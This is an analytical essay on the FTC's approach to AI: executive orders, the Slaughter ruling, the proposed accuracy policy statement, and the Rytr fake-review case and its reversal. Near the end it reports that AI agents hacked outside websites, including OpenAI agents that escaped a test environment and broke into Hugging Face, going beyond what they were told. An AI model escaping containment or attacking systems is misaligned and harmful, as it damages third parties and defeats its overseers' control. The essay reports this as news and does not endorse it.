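Trump also rejected the convention behind Biden's wording. He signed Executive Order 14215 in February 2025, placing independent regulatory agencies under White House supervision. They had to submit significant regulations for review and could not advance a reading of the law that contradicted the president's or the attorney general's.

Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, applied this approach to AI. Under section 7, the FTC's chairman "shall", in consultation with the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, issue a policy statement within 90 days on how Section 5's ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models (Federal Register, 2025). The statement also had to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". Trump had therefore decided in advance that the act overrides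 at least some such laws, whereas Biden had let the FTC decide whether to act at all.

When Trump signed the order, *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, but a challenge to it was before the Supreme Court. Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the Democratic commissioners he had removed in March, had sued to get their jobs back. Bedoya's claim ended when he resigned. A district court ruled that Slaughter could return, but the Supreme Court paused that ruling and took the case, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

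Slaughter lost on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court held 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC Act's limit on removing commissioners is unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026). The ruling lets the president remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a separate case that day.

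The president can now fire an FTC commissioner for any reason, including a refusal to carry out an order on AI. Congress designed the FTC to be independent, but the agency has lost the main legal protection for that independence. It still acts by majority vote, and the president cannot rewrite Section 5 or make a judge accept the FTC's reading of it. *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Wiley, predicts that greater presidential control will make enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. If that is right, a future president who shares Khan's views could order the FTC to revive much of her program.

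### The proposed statement on accuracy

Two days after the *Slaughter* decision, and more than three months after Trump's deadline, the Commission released a draft for public comment. TechFreedom, a think tank, had urged it to do so in March in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026). The order was addressed only to the chairman, but the Commission voted 2-0 on the draft. The FTC quoted Ferguson as saying that public input would help the agency form a policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of expanding American dominance in AI.

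The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company is likely deceiving consumers if it deliberately steers its AI system toward a goal other than accuracy without clear disclosure. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the reasoning. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, which implies that the answers are the best the technology can reasonably give. Consumers come to trust the systems, and one developer found that people accepted answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. Consumers therefore expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.

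The theory covers deliberate design, such as training a model to distort its answer to a factual question to correct "historical injustices". It does not cover ordinary mistakes, including the false statements known as hallucinations. The company's motive does not matter, even if it was trying to obey a state law. The FTC's main example of such a law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which in its view pushes companies to alter outputs to avoid disparate impact. The FTC argues that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

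Part of this is sound, because a company that secretly trained its chatbot to recommend its advertisers' products would mislead users who expected impartial advice, and Section 5 would probably apply. But the FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned specific claims about what a product could do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) and the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted. Workado, for example, had advertised a figure that others could test. Under the draft, the FTC could infer a promise of accuracy from general marketing and then object to how a company trained its model.

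The meaning of "accuracy" is therefore crucial. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC has misunderstood both the word and how developers build AI. A hiring model corrected for bias may match past managers' choices less often yet pick better employees, so whether it has lost accuracy depends on the measure. The National Consumer Law Center made a related objection in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, disputing the FTC's premise that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

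Groups that often disagree with one another raised free speech objections. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that state AI laws raise free speech problems, but urged restraint in using Section 5. Fentonmiller (2026) complained in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the FTC had not identified "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer" and had ignored Supreme Court decisions protecting speech in new media.

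Other commenters were more concerned about the effect on civil rights. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups called for the FTC to withdraw the draft. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, was more sympathetic to the FTC's starting point. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) described the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue.

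The claim about state law is the weakest part of the draft. The FTC accepts that a prominent, specific disclosure can prevent deception. So, as Steptoe pointed out, a company could adjust its system to comply with a law like Colorado's, tell users it had done so, and satisfy both governments. That would largely remove the conflict that is supposed to override the state law. According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Colorado had already repealed the regulations in question, so the example was also out of date.

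Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of August. In a final version, the FTC would tell companies how it intends to use Section 5, but the statement would not by itself override any state law. A court would have to decide whether a state law conflicts with Section 5.

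## Why did Holyoak, Ferguson and industry object, and were they right?

Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, the two Republicans on the Commission in Khan's last year as chair, agreed with her that existing law covers AI. They objected that the Democratic majority was stretching that law, above all in the case against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. Both voted against the case in September 2024. Fifteen months later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr.

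### Operation AI Comply

The FTC announced the Rytr case on September 25, 2024, along with four others, in a sweep it named Operation AI Comply. The FTC's announcement gives the votes:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it matched a human lawyer's work | 5-0 |
| Ascend Ecom | Falsely promised income from AI-powered online stores, costing consumers at least $25 million | 5-0 |
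| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Made false earnings claims for training and for stores priced at up to $35,000 | 5-0 |
| FBA Machine | Falsely guaranteed income from online stores, costing consumers more than $15.9 million | 5-0 |
| Rytr | Sold a tool for generating fake reviews | 3-2 |

In the four unanimous cases, companies had allegedly misled their own customers about what a product could do or how much it would earn them. That is ordinary deception, and the Republicans readily applied the law to it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC won permanent bans against Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders in 2025, and FBA Machine shut down permanently, according to a later update of Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024).

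The commissioners agreed again that December, voting 5-0 to charge IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". Ferguson wrote separately that if a company leaves such a claim vague, it must be able to support every reasonable reading of it.

### What Rytr sold

Rytr's assistant had 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts, story plots and reviews. To draft a review, the user chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a few words, and received up to three versions.

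The software added details that users had not given it. In one example from the FTC's *Complaint*, a user typed "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection". The software wrote a review in the voice of a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years.

Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. In December 2022, one generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, or more than 1,200 a day. Another, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

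These people were probably a small share of Rytr's customers. The company earned $3.8 million in a year and charged between $90 a year and $29 a month, so it probably had roughly 11,000 to 42,000 paying subscribers at a time. Only 630 had ever generated more than 100 reviews.

The FTC charged that Rytr had given subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, and that offering the review tool was an unfair practice. Rytr settled. The order barred it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose, according to the Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The order required no payment, and Rytr had already withdrawn the feature.

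### Was the tool unfair?

The first part of the unfairness test is substantial injury. The FTC argued that Rytr's tool was likely to "pollute the marketplace" with fake reviews, so that shoppers would waste money and honest businesses would lose sales. Holyoak (2024) answered in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. She thought the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews and assumed that users copied them without reading them. She asked why Rytr would offer several versions to compare if it expected users to do that.

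Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing and advocacy group, replied that Section 5 also covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury, so the FTC did not need to show that a review had been posted. This is correct, and the usage figures make an innocent explanation hard to believe, because nobody could honestly review 39,200 replica handbags and watches in one month.

Still, the FTC had Rytr's records and quoted reviews from them, so its staff could have searched review sites for matching text to see whether any had been posted. The Office of Technology exists to do this sort of work, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone tried. The FTC listed its Division of Advertising Practices as the contact for the case.

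Holyoak did not dispute the second part of the test, that shoppers could not reasonably avoid the injury. They cannot easily tell a convincing fake review from a real one.

Her main objection concerned the third part, the weighing of benefits. The FTC alleged that the tool had no legitimate benefits. Holyoak pointed out that it saved people time, and that some might never have posted a review without help. Even a wrong draft could be useful. A dog owner who read in a draft that a shampoo had reduced shedding might remember that her dog had shed more, and write that instead.

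This is possible but a little strained. Truth in Advertising (2024), a watchdog group, stressed that the tool did not require users to enter anything about their own experience. As Consumer Reports noted, an honest user would have had to delete most of the invented details and add real ones, so the tool would have saved little time. Rytr's website promised reviews in "four easy steps", which did not include editing. The majority overstated its case by claiming the tool had no benefits, but it was probably right that the harm was greater.

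Holyoak had a stronger argument against the order. The FTC may ban somewhat more than the exact conduct it challenged, to prevent repeat violations. But this ban would also have covered a tool that interviewed buyers about their purchases and used only their answers. A narrower order could have capped the number of reviews per product and stopped the software from inventing facts.

She also objected to making law through settlements, as she had in the Coulter case a month earlier. Other companies read a settlement as a warning, although no judge has tested the theory behind it.

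### Did Rytr supply the means to deceive?

The theory behind the other charge goes back to 1922, when the Supreme Court ruled against a clothing company that had falsely labeled its products as wool. The shops that bought them knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't. Ferguson wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the theory had since applied mainly to two groups. The first sold things that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful purpose, such as mislabeled art or punchboards for illegal lotteries. The second wrote false sales material for people further down a pyramid scheme to repeat.

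Ferguson argued that Rytr had not made any false statement to anyone and that its tool had lawful uses. If a possible unlawful use were enough for liability, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be liable too. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court protected from copyright liability in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses, even if many people also used it to infringe. Lawyers at Kelley Drye also found the charge unusual, because the FTC normally pairs it with an allegation that someone actually deceived consumers.

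The pencil comparison is weak because a pencil does not invent details, such as two years of dealings with a roofer. More importantly, Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no or almost no legitimate use, which is what the majority had alleged. So the two sides disagreed less about the law than about how people used Rytr's software, and neither had good evidence about ordinary subscribers.

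Ferguson accepted that a supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC had recently added this knowledge requirement to its proposal on impersonation, but only after commenters warned that an earlier version would catch innocent suppliers.

Consumer Reports argued that Rytr met this standard because its records showed customers generating thousands of reviews for the same products. This is the best argument for the majority's result, but the majority did not make it properly. The FTC described the records but did not allege that anyone at Rytr had looked at them or ignored a warning. Ferguson was also inconsistent about the standard. Near the end of his legal argument, he wrote that the government must show that the defendant "knew", leaving out "reason to know", which a better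 case against Rytr would have depended on.

He also objected on free speech grounds. On the majority's theory, he wrote, the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review. Consumer Reports answered that companies have no First Amendment right to engage in deceptive practices. That is a good answer for a company that posts fake reviews, but a less complete one for software that helps people write, unless nearly everything the software produces is fraudulent.

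Finally, Ferguson warned that the case risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". He thought the FTC should hold back because neither AI's critics nor its promoters understood its potential. The majority replied in December 2024, in letters to people who had commented on the settlement. The FTC (2024) wrote that the case was "narrowly focused on the facts" and did not mean that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law. The order did leave Rytr's 42 other uses alone. But the FTC did not explain in the letters how much user input or what limit on output would have made the tool lawful, which developers would have wanted to know.

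### Industry's objections

The FTC publicly answered eight comments, four supporting the order and four opposing it. The critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two trade associations, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA).

SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) asked the Commission to withdraw the order. The association, which has nearly 400 member companies, repeated the Republicans' points about speculative harm and lawful uses. It also asked why only the review function was illegal when a subscriber could write a fake review just as easily with Rytr's "Email" function.

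Consumer Reports had run a similar test on ChatGPT, which wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a Washington restaurant when asked. The group argued that the unfairness test would still treat the two products differently, because a general chatbot has far more benefits and anticipating every abuse would be much more expensive for its developer. The distinction is sensible, but it also means that the order against Rytr could have done little to reduce the supply of fake reviews.

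SIIA predicted a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry but gave no example of a product that a company had delayed or withdrawn. Its claim of harm was therefore as speculative as the one it criticized.

The association praised the other four cases in the sweep, quoted the April 2023 joint statement with approval, and urged the FTC to "remain steadfast" in applying existing law to familiar kinds of deception. It did not ask for AI to be exempt from consumer protection law. Khan therefore had the support of a major trade association, at least when the FTC sued someone for lying about a product.

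### Disputes in Khan's last week

In January 2025, Ferguson opposed sending the Justice Department a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI. He thought the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. That month, he and Holyoak also objected to the FTC publishing findings on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices, before finishing the study.

Ferguson also dissented in part from the staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, he found the report useful but objected to a section in which staff "speculate" about effects on competition, and he quoted his Rytr dissent on giving the industry room to grow. But identifying possible harms is a normal purpose of a 6(b) study.

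This was the closest either commissioner came in these disputes to criticizing the Office of Technology's work, since the office had helped explain the report to the public. Neither Rytr dissent mentions the office. The commissioners objected to the majority's legal theories and timing, and their arguments did not depend on whether the FTC employed engineers.

### The reversal

The Commission finalized the Rytr order in December 2024, again by 3-2. A year later, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners left, voted 2-0 to set it aside after the review of past orders that Trump's AI Action Plan had called for.

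The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the two dissents. The Commission found that the complaint described no likely injury, did not weigh benefits, and never alleged that Rytr knew or had reason to know of unlawful use. It concluded that, because there was no violation, the original order could not help consumers and any burden it placed on innovation was undue. The Commission did not estimate that burden or name a product that the original order had kept off the market.

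They also read the complaint in Rytr's favor. They wrote that it acknowledged a legitimate use, "creating an editable first draft of a review", but the paragraph they cited says only that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, which the original majority had presented as the danger.

Holyoak had complained that the FTC was making law without judges. The reversal had the same defect, because Rytr agreed to it and nobody argued the other side. No court has ruled on whether the original theory was sound, but the Republicans were probably right that the complaint, as written, would have been hard to defend in court. Evidence that reviews had been posted and that Rytr had ignored warnings might have saved it.

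The FTC continued to act against fake reviews. About 30 minutes after announcing the reversal, it said it had sent warning letters to ten companies under its fake-review rule, as the law firm Reed Smith pointed out. Ferguson's FTC would pursue businesses that use fake reviews, but it would need better evidence of what a toolmaker knew before pursuing one.

### AI agents and the 2026 investigation

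In 2026 the FTC had to consider a different kind of harm when several companies disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked outside websites. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a poorly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson said he saw no need yet for new laws. He criticized companies for describing AI agents as if they were people, which he regarded as a way of avoiding blame. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development.

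Five days after the event, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). A senior official described the inquiry as industry-wide in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a target. Zweifel-Keegan listed it as one. CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to request information from it, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC has not publicly said what conduct it is examining.

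Much of this fits Ferguson's Rytr dissent. In his view, Rytr's subscribers were to blame because they told the software what to write. OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so the FTC could pursue it for its own conduct without any theory about supplying tools to others. The break-in also happened, whereas the FTC never produced a Rytr review that anyone had posted. And if developers break the safety commitments they made at the White House that same week, the FTC could treat that as deception, an approach Ferguson has always supported.

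But his comparison with a tool doesn't quite fit the incidents, because the agents went beyond what people had told them to do. To hold a developer liable for that, the FTC would probably have to argue that careless deployment was unfair, as it did against Rite Aid. It would then need to show substantial injury to consumers, as Holyoak insisted in the dissent that Ferguson joined. An attack on a platform for developers may not count as that kind of injury.

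The Rytr reversal could also make it harder to hold a developer liable when a customer sends an agent to attack someone. Under the 2025 order, a supplier is liable if it has reason to know that its customer will break the law. Knowing generally that some customers misuse agents may not be enough. Khan had wanted to hold companies further up the supply chain liable, and Ferguson's rule makes that difficult.

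An industry-wide inquiry into possible dangers also departs from his advice in 2024, when he called ignorance about AI "a reason to stay our hand". He can fairly answer that the hacks gave him grounds to investigate, and that investigating is not the same as bringing charges.

The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy is much harder to reconcile with the dissent. Fentonmiller complains that the FTC named no deceived consumer, but this is not decisive because, as Ferguson noted in the Rytr case, the agency need not prove that a claim fooled anyone in particular. The free speech problem is more serious. Ferguson, who worried about a ban on Microsoft Word, now proposes to give the FTC the role in judging accuracy that Noble and Tsukayama objected to. He also wrote in 2024 that "we should not bend the law to get at AI", but the draft's broad theory of deception, and its use against state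 AI laws, come close to doing so.
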